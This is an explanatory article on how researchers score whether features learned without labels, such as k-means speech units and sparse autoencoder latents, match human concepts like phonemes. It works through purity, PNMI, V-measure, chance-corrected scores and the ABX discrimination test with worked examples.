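# Measuring whether features learned without labels correspond to human concepts

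## What does it mean for a learned feature to correspond to a human concept?

Some machine learning systems form categories from unlabelled data. A clustering algorithm run on recorded speech groups similar slices of sound, and many of the groups resemble consonants and vowels. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained on the internal activity of another network, splits that activity into thousands of components, some of which become active mainly on text about one recognisable topic. Researchers have to measure whether such features match the categories people use or only overlap with them. Speech researchers worked on this problem well before interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, took it up. It is relevant to ontology identification, the problem of finding what in an AI's internal picture of the world corresponds to a given human concept.

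### Learning without labels

Unsupervised learning methods look for patterns in examples that have no labels or scores. *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Mohamed, Lee et al., 2022) lists k-means clustering and autoencoders among the standard methods.

K-means sorts points into k clusters, where k is a number the researcher chooses. It starts with k provisional centres, assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments settle. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) used k-means to train a speech model that turns a recording into a sequence of vectors, one for each 20-millisecond frame of sound. They first clustered frames into 100 groups using 39 simple acoustic measurements, and trained the network to predict the group numbers of masked frames. They then ran k-means again,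 with 500 clusters, on the 768 numbers that a middle layer of the trained network computed for each frame. Each of these clusters is a learned unit, found without any reference to phonemes, and a second of speech becomes a string of fifty unit numbers.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also works on vectors, usually the activations that a language model computes for each token, a word or piece of a word. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out the common form. The encoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $D$ entries and computes $M$ numbers from it, where $M$, the dictionary size, is usually much larger than $D$. It then sets all but the $K$ largest to zero, which leaves the sparse code $\mathbf{z}$. From $\mathbf{z}$ alone, the decoder rebuilds an approximation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ of the original vector:

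$$a = E(x - p) + q, \qquad z = \max(0, \mathrm{TopK}(a)), \qquad \hat{x} = Gz + r$$

Here $a$ holds the encoder's $M$ numbers before the cut, and the maximum sets any negative numbers that remain after it to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $E$ and $G$ and the vectors $p$, $q$ and $r$ to make the squared distance between $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and $\mathbf{x}$ small. Each of the $M$ entries of $\mathbf{z}$ is a latent, which is active on an input if its value is above zero. Each latent has a column in the decoder matrix $G$, a fixed direction that the decoder adds to the reconstruction in proportion to the latent's value. As an example of current sizes, the SAEs in the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection for the Qwen language models, have about 32,000 to 128,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 can be active on any one token.

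Only a few SAE latents are meant to be active at once because a large body of text covers many concepts, while any one sentence contains few. Single neurons in a language model tend to respond to many unrelated things, and researchers hope that each latent will respond to a narrower range. Peng and colleagues report that early SAEs on a small language model yielded latents that people could summarize as "Arabic text" or as citations in scientific papers. But SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction from a few active latents, and k-means rewards compact clusters. Neither objective includes human concepts, so researchers have to check for correspondence afterwards.

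### Phonemes as an answer key

In speech, the human categories are phonemes. A phoneme is a sound category that distinguishes words in a given language, as /t/ and /m/ distinguish "top" from "mop" in English. A phone is a speech sound as someone pronounces it, whether or not it distinguishes words. The /t/ of "top" comes with a puff of air, called aspiration, and the /t/ of "stop" does not, so these are two phones, [tʰ] and [t]. (Linguists put phonemes between slashes and phones in square brackets.) No two English words differ only in aspiration, so the two phones are allophones, context-dependent pronunciations of the single phoneme /t/. Broeders and Gussenhoven write in *Allophones*, part of a textbook on American English, that /p/, /t/ and /k/ are aspirated at the start of a strong syllable unless an /s/ comes before them in that syllable. In Thai, aspiration does distinguish words, so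 the two sounds belong to two phonemes.

A language can have many more phones than phonemes. Dresher's *The Phoneme* describes Pitta-Pitta, an Australian language with three vowel phonemes and at least eight vowel sounds. The sound a speaker produces depends on stress, on nearby consonants and on whether a consonant closes the syllable, but each vowel position in a word allows only three choices. The variants of a phoneme belong together because of their function in the language. K-means groups by similarity alone, so it may well put the two kinds of English /t/ into different units.

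To score learned units, a researcher needs a list of the human categories that count as correct, called a reference inventory. *DiscoPhon* (Poli, Khentout and colleagues, 2026) uses phoneme inventories for twelve languages, ranging from 27 phonemes for Turkish to 42 each for Japanese and Mandarin.

The researcher also needs to know which phoneme each frame belongs to, and can find out with forced alignment software. The software looks up each word of the recording's transcript in a pronunciation dictionary to get the expected sequence of phonemes. It then uses an acoustic model, a statistical model of how each phoneme sounds, to find the timing of that sequence that best fits the recording. McAuliffe, Gunter and colleagues (2026), in *Montreal Forced Aligner and the state of speech-to-text alignment in 2026*, tested the most widely used aligner on English, Japanese and Korean and found mean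 boundary errors below 15 milliseconds. That is less than one HuBERT frame, so misplaced boundaries should mostly affect frames at the edges of a phoneme.

Each frame has two labels, a unit number from the clustering and a phoneme from the alignment, and scoring means counting how often each unit occurs with each phoneme. Hsu and colleagues summarized these counts with a few measures, including purity and phone-normalized mutual information (PNMI), the fraction of uncertainty about the phone that knowing the unit removes.

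### What "corresponds" can mean

Peng and colleagues call a feature interpretable if its values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept, where a concept is a characteristic that an input may or may not have. In practice, "corresponds" covers at least four claims, and a feature can satisfy some but not all of them.

Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames, of which 100 are /t/. Of these, 60 are aspirated (pronounced with a puff of air), as in "top", and 40 are unaspirated, as in "stop". Unit 7 contains only the 60 aspirated frames. Unit 12 contains the 40 unaspirated frames and 30 frames of /d/. Mixing the two is plausible because an unaspirated English /t/ sounds much like a /d/.

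The weakest claim is that the feature co-occurs with the concept. Both units meet this standard for /t/. One in ten frames overall is /t/, compared with four in seven frames from unit 12. Any measure of statistical dependence can test this claim. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares what philosophers, neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists mean by "representation", puts this sense at the bottom of its scale. By this standard, a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. The standard is easy to meet, since nearly any layer of a network that processes speech will carry some information about phonemes.

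A stronger claim is that the feature separates the concept from others, meaning it is active on the concept and inactive elsewhere. Unit 7 does this, but unit 12 does not because it mixes /t/ with /d/. Testing for separation requires labels for neighbouring concepts as well as the target, and the result depends on which neighbours are chosen. Unit 12 would get a perfect score on a test that compared /t/ frames only with vowel frames.

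A further claim is that the feature alone detects the concept. This is not true of unit 7, which misses 40 of the 100 frames of /t/. Testing the claim requires starting from the concept and counting the features needed to cover it. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ran such a test on SAEs for two language models, using generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain. Most latents were informative about only one of these properties, but each property was spread over many latents. A simple classifier's accuracy generally levelled off at about ten latents. It is debatable whether this spread is a fault, since units 7 and 12 between them come close to the two allophones of /t/, which are categories a linguist would recognise.

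All three claims concern correlations within one dataset, and those correlations can mislead. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, imagine an experimenter who looks for the brain's response to the ripeness of apples, using a variety in which the red apples tend to be ripe and the green ones do not. A response to colour would look like a response to ripeness. Using a variety that can be green even when ripe would solve this problem. The same problem can arise in speech. If one person with a distinctive voice supplied most of the /t/ frames, a unit that tracked the voice would look like a unit for /t/.

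The fourth claim is therefore that changing the concept changes the feature. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute, such as a bird whose belly changes from solid-coloured to striped. The paper first matches a set of latents to each attribute. A set scores 1 on an image if any of its latents is active and 0 if none is, and its response to a pair is the score after the change minus the score before. The response should be +1 for the attribute added and −1 for the attribute removed, and averaging over many pairs shows how reliably the latents respond. In these experiments, larger dictionaries improved the statistical match between latents and attributes but tended to worsen the response to controlled changes, so measuring co-occurrence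 cannot replace testing by intervention.

This differs from the converse experiment, in which the researcher changes the feature and observes the model's output. Mueller and colleagues also did this by steering, which means setting a latent's value artificially. Steering the latent that best matched one property often shifted several others, even though the latents had scored well on separation. Pohl and colleagues treat whether anything downstream uses the response as a separate dimension, which they call functionality. A latent could track a concept in the input faithfully even if the model made little use of that latent.

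### Why speech is a useful test case, and where the comparison stops

Nobody knows the correct features for most of what a language model represents. Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) point out in *SAGE* that evaluators therefore either use toy models and other stand-ins with predefined features, or need extensive prior knowledge of how a real model carries out a task. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four types of SAE on synthetic data with known features. Three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features while explaining about 71 percent of the variance, so accurate reconstruction is poor evidence of correspondence. But synthetic data has whatever structure its designers gave it, so it is hard to know how far this result applies to a real model.

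Speech avoids part of this difficulty. The data is real, and the reference categories, phonemes, come from outside machine learning. There are only a few dozen of them, linguists have studied them for more than a century, and forced alignment can label every frame. The input also doesn't reveal the categories. Text comes already divided into words or characters, but speech, as Mohamed and colleagues point out, is a continuous signal with no marked boundaries and no ready vocabulary. Poli and colleagues note that even linguists find it difficult to say how many phonemes a language has, so the reference is imperfect, but it is still a good deal more than interpretability researchers usually have. The two fields' methods can also be compared directly. *AudioSAE* (2026) describes SAEs trained on every encoder layer of HuBERT and of Whisper, another speech model, so researchers can score k-means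 units and SAE latents from one model against the same phone labels.

Two differences limit how far the lessons carry over. K-means assigns each frame to exactly one of 500 clusters, or units, and the phone, the speaker's voice and the neighbouring sounds all affect which one. If the voice changes the vectors enough, that alone will split one phoneme across several units. An SAE with 32,768 latents and 50 active at a time has roughly $10^{161}$ possible combinations, and one latent can mark the phone while another marks the voice. This affects the scoring. Measures such as PNMI rely on a table of unit counts in which each frame appears once. Latents do not divide the data this way, so each one needs its own yes-or-no comparison with each concept, and two latents active on the same token need not be alternatives to each other.

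The human categories differ as well. A phoneme inventory is short and closed, and every frame of a recording falls under one of its entries or under silence. Human concepts have no such list, so evaluations use samples. Of two large evaluations that Peng and colleagues discuss, one used 113 classification tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and the other used 500 concepts. If a speech unit matches no phoneme, the researcher can be fairly sure that it matches nothing in the inventory. A latent that matches none of 500 concepts may be meaningless, or it may match a concept that nobody put on the list, and Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are best at finding unforeseen concepts. A failure to match is therefore weaker evidence against a latent than against a speech unit. A match is easier to interpret, but even a perfect score on 500 concepts would not show what most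 of the tens of thousands of latents in a large dictionary do.

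## How do speech researchers score discovered units against phonemes?

Clustering assigns each frame of a recording a unit number, and forced alignment assigns it a phone. Researchers count how often each unit occurs with each phone, convert the counts to proportions, and compute one or more scores from them. The choice of score matters because different scores computed from the same counts can rank two systems differently.

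### From a recording to a table of counts

Each frame gets the phone whose interval in the alignment contains it. With 20-millisecond frames, a vowel that lasts 200 milliseconds supplies ten frames and a 40-millisecond consonant supplies two. (Speech papers usually call these labels phones, although labels from a pronunciation dictionary are strictly phonemes.)

Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of frames that have phone $i$ and unit $j$, and let $T$ be the total number of frames. Dividing each count by $T$ gives the joint distribution of phones and units, and summing over units or over phones gives the share of frames that each phone or unit takes up:

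$$p(i,j) = \frac{n_{ij}}{T}, \qquad p(i) = \sum_j p(i,j), \qquad p(j) = \sum_i p(i,j)$$

All the scores below use only these numbers. Suppose a recording has 100 frames (50 of /a/, 30 of /i/ and 20 of /s/) and two systems divide it as follows.

| Unit | /a/ | /i/ | /s/ | Frames in unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 45 |
| A2 | 10 | 25 | 0 | 35 |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B1 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
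| B2 | 22 | 2 | 0 | 24 |
| B3 | 3 | 15 | 0 | 18 |
| B4 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| B5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B6 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

System A has roughly one unit per phone but misplaces 15 vowel frames. System B misplaces only five, but it has twice as many units and splits every phone across at least two of them.

Labrak, Dufour and Rouvier (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training*, used aligned English audiobook recordings to plot the overlap between phonemes and 125 k-means units from WavLM, a speech model similar to HuBERT. Phonemes formed the rows and units the columns, with darker cells for greater overlap. The plot had a clear diagonal, strongest for silence, some vowels, and consonants such as /s/, /f/ and /m/. K-means numbers its clusters arbitrarily, so a diagonal appears only after someone sorts the columns, and even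 fairly poor units would produce one. The cells away from the diagonal are more informative. There, they found little confusion between dissimilar sounds, while related vowels tended to share units.

The counts also depend on the alignment. Akavarapu, Daniel and Jäger (2026), in *Phoneme- and Word-Level Metrics Using Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Forced Alignment Evaluation*, reversed the usual procedure by keeping the clustering fixed and using the score to grade the alignment. They moved hand-placed boundaries in English recordings by about 45 to 210 milliseconds on average, and the agreement between phonemes and clusters fell steadily as the shifts grew. Across 85 languages, spacing the phonemes evenly through the speech gave an average score of 0.09, compared with about 0.24 for real aligners.

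Alignment error is probably a minor concern for English, where good aligners are off by less than a frame on average. But the most widely used aligner failed outright on some of the 85 languages, so a low score in a little-studied language may reflect a bad alignment rather than bad units.

### Purity and inverse purity

Purity is the share of frames that carry the most common phone of their unit. Inverse purity is the share of frames that fall in the most common unit of their phone:

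$$\text{purity} = \sum_j \max_i \, p(i,j), \qquad \text{inverse purity} = \sum_i \max_j \, p(i,j)$$

For System A, the largest counts in the three units are 40, 25 and 20, so purity is 0.85. The largest counts for the three phones are also 40, 25 and 20, so inverse purity is 0.85 too. For System B, the largest counts in the six units add up to 95, so purity is 0.95. But the largest counts for /a/, /i/ and /s/ are only 25, 15 and 10, so inverse purity is 0.50.

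Purity is the share of frames someone would get right if they transcribed the recording by replacing each unit with its most common phone. This is useful to anyone who has a few labels and wants to turn units into a transcript. Inverse purity measures how much of a phone someone would find by looking at a single unit. System B splits /s/ between two units, so they would find only half of the /s/ frames in either one, even though both units contain only /s/.

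A system can score above zero on both measures without distinguishing any sounds. If it put all 100 frames in one unit, its purity would be 0.50, because half the frames are /a/, and its inverse purity would be a perfect 1. Giving every frame its own unit would make purity perfect. For this reason, Hsu and colleagues warn against comparing the purity of systems with different numbers of units.

Papers use the name "cluster purity" for two different scores. Hsu and colleagues call purity "phone purity" and inverse purity "cluster purity". Glarner, Ebbers and Häb-Umbach (2021), in *Voice Conversion Based Speaker Normalization for Acoustic Unit Discovery*, use "cluster purity" for what Hsu and colleagues call phone purity, and their best system scores 42 percent on English with 80 units. Chang, Liu and Glass (2023), in *Self-supervised Fine-tuning for Improved Content Representations by Speaker-invariant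 Clustering*, follow Hsu and colleagues and report a cluster purity of 0.154 for HuBERT with 256 units. Comparing these two figures would make the system of Glarner and colleagues look far better, but the HuBERT figure that corresponds to their 42 percent is its phone purity, 0.639.

### Phone-normalized mutual information

Purity uses only the largest count in each unit and ignores how the remaining frames are distributed. Phone-normalized mutual information (PNMI) uses the whole table. It starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If $P$ is the phone of a randomly chosen frame and $U$ is its unit, then

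$$H(P) = -\sum_i p(i)\log_2 p(i), \qquad H(U) = -\sum_j p(j)\log_2 p(j)$$

Entropy is zero when only one outcome is possible, and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. In the example, $H(P)$ is 1.49 bits. The conditional entropy $H(P \mid U)$ is the uncertainty about the phone that remains, on average, after someone has learned the unit. The difference between the two is the mutual information, and dividing it by $H(P)$ gives PNMI:

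$$I(P;U) = H(P) - H(P\mid U) = \sum_{i,j} p(i,j)\log_2\frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)}, \qquad \text{PNMI} = \frac{I(P;U)}{H(P)}$$

(The first expanded version of this formula in the HuBERT paper lacks the minus sign in $H(P)$, and anyone who coded it literally would get negative scores.)

For System A, the uncertainty that remains within unit A1 is 0.50 bits, because 40 of its 45 frames are /a/. Unit A2 is more mixed, with 0.86 bits, and unit A3 has none. Weighting these by the units' sizes gives

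$$0.45 \times 0.50 + 0.35 \times 0.86 + 0.20 \times 0 \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

Knowing the unit therefore removes 0.96 of the original 1.49 bits, so PNMI is 0.64. For System B, 0.22 bits remain after the unit is known, so PNMI is 0.85.

System B scores higher on both PNMI and purity here, but the two measures can disagree. Suppose 60 percent of the frames in each of two equally sized units are /t/. In the first unit the other 40 percent are all /d/, while in the second they are spread evenly over ten other phones. Both units contribute equally to purity, but the remaining uncertainty is 0.97 bits in the first and 2.30 bits in the second, so PNMI is higher for a system whose errors stay within a few phones. Chang and colleagues found such a disagreement between real models with 256 units each. HuBERT had the higher purity, at 0.639 to WavLM's 0.624, but WavLM had the higher PNMI, at 0.640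 to 0.630. The differences are small, but which model ranks first depends on the measure used.

Silence can inflate PNMI, because it usually counts as one of the phones and is often easy to recognise. Suppose the example recording also had 20 frames of silence and System A put them all in a unit of their own. System A's purity would rise only from 0.85 to 0.875, but its PNMI would rise from 0.64 to 0.77, even though it would still confuse the vowels as before. Two research teams that trim different amounts of silence from their recordings could therefore report quite different PNMI for the same units.

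### Scores that fall when phones are split

PNMI does not fall when a system divides a phone among several units. Cutting unit A3 in half at random would leave it at 0.64. Researchers who count such splitting as an error need a score that also depends on the entropy of the units. One option is the symmetric normalized mutual information (NMI) that Glarner and colleagues use:

$$\text{symmetric NMI} = \frac{2\,I(P;U)}{H(P)+H(U)}$$

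V-measure arrives at the same number from another direction. It is the harmonic mean of two scores, homogeneity and completeness:

$$h = \frac{I(P;U)}{H(P)}, \qquad c = \frac{I(P;U)}{H(U)}, \qquad V = \frac{2hc}{h+c}$$

Homogeneity is the same as PNMI. Completeness is high when knowing the phone is enough to predict the unit. Substituting $h$ and $c$ into the formula for $V$ gives $2I(P;U)/(H(P)+H(U))$, which is symmetric NMI, so reporting both V-measure and symmetric NMI adds no information.

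The two systems tie on this score, at 0.64, but System A has a homogeneity of 0.64 and a completeness of 0.63, while System B has 0.85 and 0.51. System B provides 0.31 bits more information about the phone than System A does, which adds 0.62 to the numerator. The entropy of its units is also 0.97 bits higher, which adds 0.97 to the denominator. Since 0.62 divided by 0.97 is also 0.64, the ratio hardly changes.

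Even the method of averaging can break the tie. Akavarapu and colleagues divide the mutual information by $\sqrt{H(P)H(U)}$, the geometric mean of the two entropies, which gives 0.64 for System A and 0.66 for System B. All three versions are called normalized mutual information, so readers can't compare scores across papers unless each paper states its denominator.

Malan, Slabbert and Kamper (2026), in *Revisiting Lexicon Evaluation in Unsupervised Word Discovery*, check such scores against four properties that a good clustering score should have. One is that dividing a category among more clusters should always lower the score. V-measure has this property, but the combination of purity and inverse purity does not, because inverse purity depends only on the largest unit for each phone. If System B split unit B2 into two halves, each with 11 frames of /a/ and one of /i/, its purity and inverse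 purity would stay at 0.95 and 0.50, but its V-measure would fall from 0.64 to 0.60.

V-measure also lacks the property that clustering researchers call "rag bag". A score with this property drops less when a misplaced frame lands in a unit that is already mixed than when it lands in a clean one. V-measure is therefore not much help to someone who wants a few very reliable units and doesn't mind a messy remainder.

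### Correcting for chance

None of these scores corrects for chance agreement. The earlier system that gives each of the 100 frames its own unit has discovered nothing, but its PNMI is 1 and its symmetric NMI is 0.37.

Adjusted mutual information corrects for this by subtracting the average mutual information of shuffled tables from that of the real one. Shuffling the unit numbers among the frames keeps each unit the same size but breaks any connection with the phones. The score then rescales the difference so that a perfect match scores 1 and chance scores 0. With one unit per frame, every shuffled table still has a single frame in each unit, so the real and shuffled values are equal and the adjusted score is 0.

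The adjusted Rand index also corrects for chance, but it works with pairs of frames. A pair counts as an agreement if its two frames share both a phone and a unit, or share neither. The 100 frames form 4,950 pairs, of which 1,850 share a phone. System A puts 1,325 of those 1,850 pairs in the same unit, while System B does so for only 808. But System A also puts 450 pairs with different phones in the same unit, compared with only 89 for System B. After the correction for chance, System A scores clearly higher, with an index of 0.58 against 0.46 for System B.

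| Score | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Inverse purity | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| PNMI, or homogeneity | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Completeness | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Symmetric NMI, or V-measure | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| NMI with a geometric mean | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0.58 | 0.46 |

Which system is better depends on what the units are for. An engineer who wants to train a language model on units instead of text mostly needs them to preserve the differences between phones, and would choose System B for its higher PNMI. A linguist who wants to draw up a phoneme inventory for an undocumented language would prefer System A, because System B gives six candidate sounds when there are only three. Symmetric NMI combines homogeneity and completeness into one score, which can hide the difference that matters to both users, as the tie shows. It seems better to report the two separately.

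Correcting for chance usually matters less in speech than the extreme example suggests, because speech datasets are large. *DiscoPhon*, the twelve-language benchmark by Poli and colleagues, has test sets with two hours of speech per language, or about 360,000 frames. If the frames were independent, 256 units and 40 phones would produce roughly 0.02 bits of mutual information by chance, compared with up to 5.3 bits of uncertainty about the phone. Neighbouring frames resemble each other, so the real figure is somewhat higher, but still small. The correction matters much more for rare phones, short recordings and very large sets of units.

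### HuBERT and the standard trio

Purity, inverse purity and PNMI became a standard set of measures through the HuBERT paper, where Hsu and colleagues used them to evaluate the clusters that served as training targets. Their baseline, k-means on simple acoustic measurements, had a purity of 0.335, an inverse purity of 0.099 and a PNMI of 0.255 with 100 units. With 500 units, the scores were 0.356, 0.031 and 0.287, so the extra units added very little information about the phone. Clustering the activations of a middle layer of the partly trained HuBERT network gave a much higher PNMI, about 0.58 with 100 units and 0.69 with 500. The network was trained without phone labels, so this is good evidence that predicting masked sound makes phones easier to separate.

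Hsu and colleagues also ran k-means ten times for each setting to measure how much PNMI varies by chance, and found a standard deviation of at most 0.012. Training k-means on 100 hours of speech instead of one hour raised the average PNMI by no more than 0.012. A difference of 0.01 between two models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Scores can differ even more between papers. Hsu and colleagues reported a PNMI of 0.704 for 500 k-means units from HuBERT's second round of training, using layer 9. Later work with layer 11 of the same base model found 0.669. The choice of layer explains some of that gap, and differences in the alignments may explain some of the rest.

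A perfect PNMI of 1 is also a poor guide to what is achievable. As an upper reference, Hsu and colleagues scored labels from a supervised speech recogniser trained on transcripts, with 8,976 categories based on letters and their neighbours. Those labels had a PNMI of 0.809. A recogniser built on phones might have done better, because English spelling matches English sounds loosely.

The figure of 0.669 comes from Poli, Chemla and Dupoux's *Improving Spoken Language Modeling with Phoneme Classification* (2024), which tested how training a model with phone labels changes its units. They took the standard HuBERT model, added a layer with one output for each of 40 phonemes, and trained it to predict the phoneme of every frame in 100 hours of aligned English speech. It classified 94 percent of frames correctly in clean recordings and 90 percent in harder ones. They then ran k-means on the activations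 of the layer below the added one to get 500 units, and compared these with units from the original model.

| Score | Before phoneme training | After phoneme training |
|---|---|---|
| PNMI | 0.669 | 0.846 |
| Purity | 0.685 | 0.858 |
| Inverse purity | 0.093 | 0.131 |

PNMI and purity rose steeply, as expected, but inverse purity remained low. Even after the model had learned the exact categories that the score uses, the most common unit for a phone contained on average only 13 percent of that phone's frames.

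The inverse purity of 0.093 is mostly a result of the number of units. If 500 units are split evenly among 40 phones, each phone gets 12 or 13 units, and the largest of them holds about 8 percent of the phone's frames. The score is already close to that, and it can't rise much as long as k-means keeps all 500 units in use. A low inverse purity with this many units therefore shows that no single unit can be identified as the model's /a/, but not that the model has failed to learn phonemes.

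The splits probably depend on neighbouring sounds. In a separate test based on distances between sounds, Poli and colleagues found signs that the original model's units group by phoneme and that different units within a group correspond to different neighbouring sounds. For example, an /a/ after /b/ may get a different unit from an /a/ after /s/. Such splits lower inverse purity, even though a phonetician might find the extra detail useful.

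### Where the scores stand

Researchers still regularly use all three measures. In English, the best scores for k-means units from unlabelled speech have changed little since HuBERT, at least with 256 units. In *SpidR*, Poli, Luthra and colleagues (2025) compared their new speech model with older ones on audiobooks. PNMI was 0.637 for HuBERT, 0.667 for WavLM and 0.636 for SpidR.

Scores are mostly lower for other languages. The *DiscoPhon* baselines are models whose original training included none of the twelve test languages. With 256 units, their average PNMI on the six final test languages, which include English, was between 0.49 and 0.59. Further training on ten hours of unlabelled speech in each language raised it to between 0.54 and 0.65.

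In *Multilingual Multi-Speaker Unit Vocoders*, Kothari, Gangwar and colleagues (2026) reported much lower figures for Bengali, Hindi, Tamil and Telugu. With 500 units, purity was between 0.29 and 0.34 and PNMI between 0.17 and 0.22. These figures do not mean that phonemes in these languages are harder to find, because they fitted one set of units to 22 languages at once and took the units from a deep layer chosen for information about meaning. At 500 units, similar sounds in different languages often shared a unit.

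Higher scores tend to go with more useful models. Chang and colleagues clustered each layer of three speech models and compared the clusters' PNMI with the errors that a small recogniser made using that layer. The rank correlation with phoneme error was very strong, at −0.90, but it covers a wide range of layers, including poor ones, and the relationship is much looser among good models. In the SpidR experiments, Poli, Luthra and colleagues trained language models on each set of units and tested whether they could tell real words from made-up ones. The model was right 71.9 percent of the time with SpidR's units and 65.5 percent with HuBERT's, although the two sets had almost the same PNMI. WavLM's units had the highest PNMI but came second, at 69.7 percent. *An Exploration of Mamba for Speech Self-Supervised Models* (2025) similarly reports that a new type of network had slightly higher peak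 purity than a standard one but did worse at speech recognition after further training.

One likely reason is that all these scores treat a recording as an unordered collection of frames. Long sounds supply more frames and so influence the result more, a bias that Malan and colleagues also point out in scoring whole words. A system could do badly on short consonants like /t/ and /d/, which distinguish many English words, and still score well because it does well on vowels and silences.

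The scores also ignore the order of the frames. Suppose a system labels one frame in the middle of a ten-frame /a/ as /i/. For purity, this is one mistake in ten. But the sequence of sounds becomes /a/, /i/, /a/, which has two more sounds than the single vowel the speaker said.

*DiscoPhon* therefore adds a phone error rate. It replaces each unit with the phoneme it most often coincides with, merges consecutive repeats, and counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the result into the true phoneme sequence, as a percentage of the true sequence's length. Two versions of SpidR that differed only in their training data had nearly identical PNMI on the test languages (0.586 and 0.581), but their phone error rates were 85 and 64 percent, respectively.

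## Can a system tell phonemes apart without having phoneme categories?

All the scores so far are calculated from a table of units and phones, so they apply only to systems that sort speech into units. Many systems produce only vectors, which can be more or less similar without forming groups. Researchers can still measure whether such a system discriminates between two phonemes, meaning that its vectors for them differ reliably. To have a category for /r/, a system must also represent the /r/ in "red" and the /r/ in "fry", spoken by two different people, as the same kind of sound. Several speech models discriminate well but categorise badly, and some researchers think the same is true of infants in their first year.

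### The ABX test

The usual measure of discrimination is the ABX test, which compares three short recordings. A and X belong to one category, and B belongs to another. A trial counts as correct if the system's representation of X is closer to A than to B. *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2015* (Versteegh, Thiollière and colleagues, 2015) used sequences of three phonemes that differ only in the middle one, such as "beg" and "bag". Sequences that aren't words, such as "api" and "ati", are also allowed, because a small set of recordings contains too few pairs of words that differ in a single sound.

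Suppose A and X are two recordings of "beg" and B is a recording of "bag". The researcher runs the model on the full recordings and uses a forced alignment to cut out the vectors for each sequence. The three stretches usually differ in length, so matching them frame by frame could compare a vowel with a consonant. Dynamic time warping avoids this by pairing the frames of two recordings in order, letting one frame pair with several where a speaker held a sound longer, and choosing the pairing with the smallest total distance. The distance between the recordings, $d$, is the average distance between paired frames. For most vectors, researchers measure the distance between two frames as the angle between their vectors.

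Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2020), in *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021*, count errors trial by trial. If $a$ and $x$ are two different recordings of "beg" and $b$ is a recording of "bag", the trial's error is

$$\varepsilon(a,b,x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is closer to } b \\ 0.5 & \text{if there is a tie} \\ 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is closer to } a \end{cases}$$

With $m$ recordings of "beg" and $n$ of "bag", there are $m(m-1)n$ possible trials, and the error rate is the average of $\varepsilon$ over all of them. The final score averages this rate with the one for the reverse case, in which A and X are "bag" and B is "beg". Random distances give an error of 50 percent, and a system that labels every frame with its correct phoneme gets 0. (The 2015 paper describes the comparison the wrong way round in words, but its formula is right.)

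In the within-speaker condition, all three recordings come from one person. In the across-speaker condition, A and B come from one person and X from another, so the system has to match two "begs" spoken in different voices. The researcher averages the results over speakers, then over neighbouring sounds, and then over pairs of phonemes, so each pair has equal weight, unlike in PNMI, where long sounds count for more. The test assumes that the frames cut out for a phoneme mostly contain that phoneme. *Probing the phon\* representations of the Mimi codebooks* (2026) points out that this is untrue of a system with 80-millisecond tokens.

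### Why the Zero Resource Speech Challenges adopted it

The test became standard through the Zero Resource Speech Challenges, competitions to build speech systems from raw audio without text or expert labels. *Self-supervised language learning from raw audio* (Dunbar, Hamilakis and Dupoux, 2022) reports six editions between 2015 and 2021, with 115 entries from 29 teams. Children learn to talk before they can read, so the task is possible. It is also useful, because ordinary speech technology depends on transcripts and many languages have no writing system.

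The 2015 edition used about five hours of American English conversation and two and a half hours of read speech in Xitsonga, a language of southern Africa. Entrants could submit strings of discrete units, lists of probabilities or continuous vectors, but a score such as purity works only for discrete units. The usual alternative was to train a classifier to predict phonemes from each system's output. Versteegh and colleagues objected that a classifier trained on labels can separate sounds that nobody could separate without them, so it can hide defects that would ruin a system meant to work without labels. They also objected that the classifier's accuracy depends on how well its type suits the output, which makes comparisons between formats unfair. The ABX test needs only a measure of distance between outputs, so it involves no training and no decision about which unit stands for which phoneme.

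Dunbar, Hamilakis and Dupoux also give a linguistic reason for the organisers' decision to test whether discovered units keep words such as "fly" and "fry" apart. Units might do this, as phonemes do, without resembling phonemes. The choice was sensible for engineering, but it means the organisers never intended a good score as evidence of phoneme categories.

For English in 2015, simple acoustic measurements gave an ABX error of 15.6 percent within speakers and 28.1 percent across speakers. A recogniser trained on transcripts gave 12.1 and 16.0 percent. Systems trained without labels soon did better than supervised references of this kind, but they made less progress towards a compact set of categories. In the 2020 edition of the challenge, entrants had to produce discrete codes, and the organisers measured the codes' ABX error and bitrate, the number of bits needed for each second of speech.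 Dunbar, Karadayi and colleagues (2020), in *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2020*, concluded that even the best codes were about ten times more detailed than a phonemic transcription.

### Good discrimination from poor clusters

Van Niekerk, Nortje and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Speaker Information in Self-Supervised Models to Improve Zero-Resource Speech Processing*, measured discrimination and clustering on the same model. The model was trained on about 6,000 hours of English using contrastive predictive coding, in which a network learns to pick out the true continuation of a recording from among decoys. The researchers standardised the model's vectors for each speaker, which removes much of the effect of the voice, then sorted them into 50 units with k-means. Forced alignment supplied labels from 41 phone classes.

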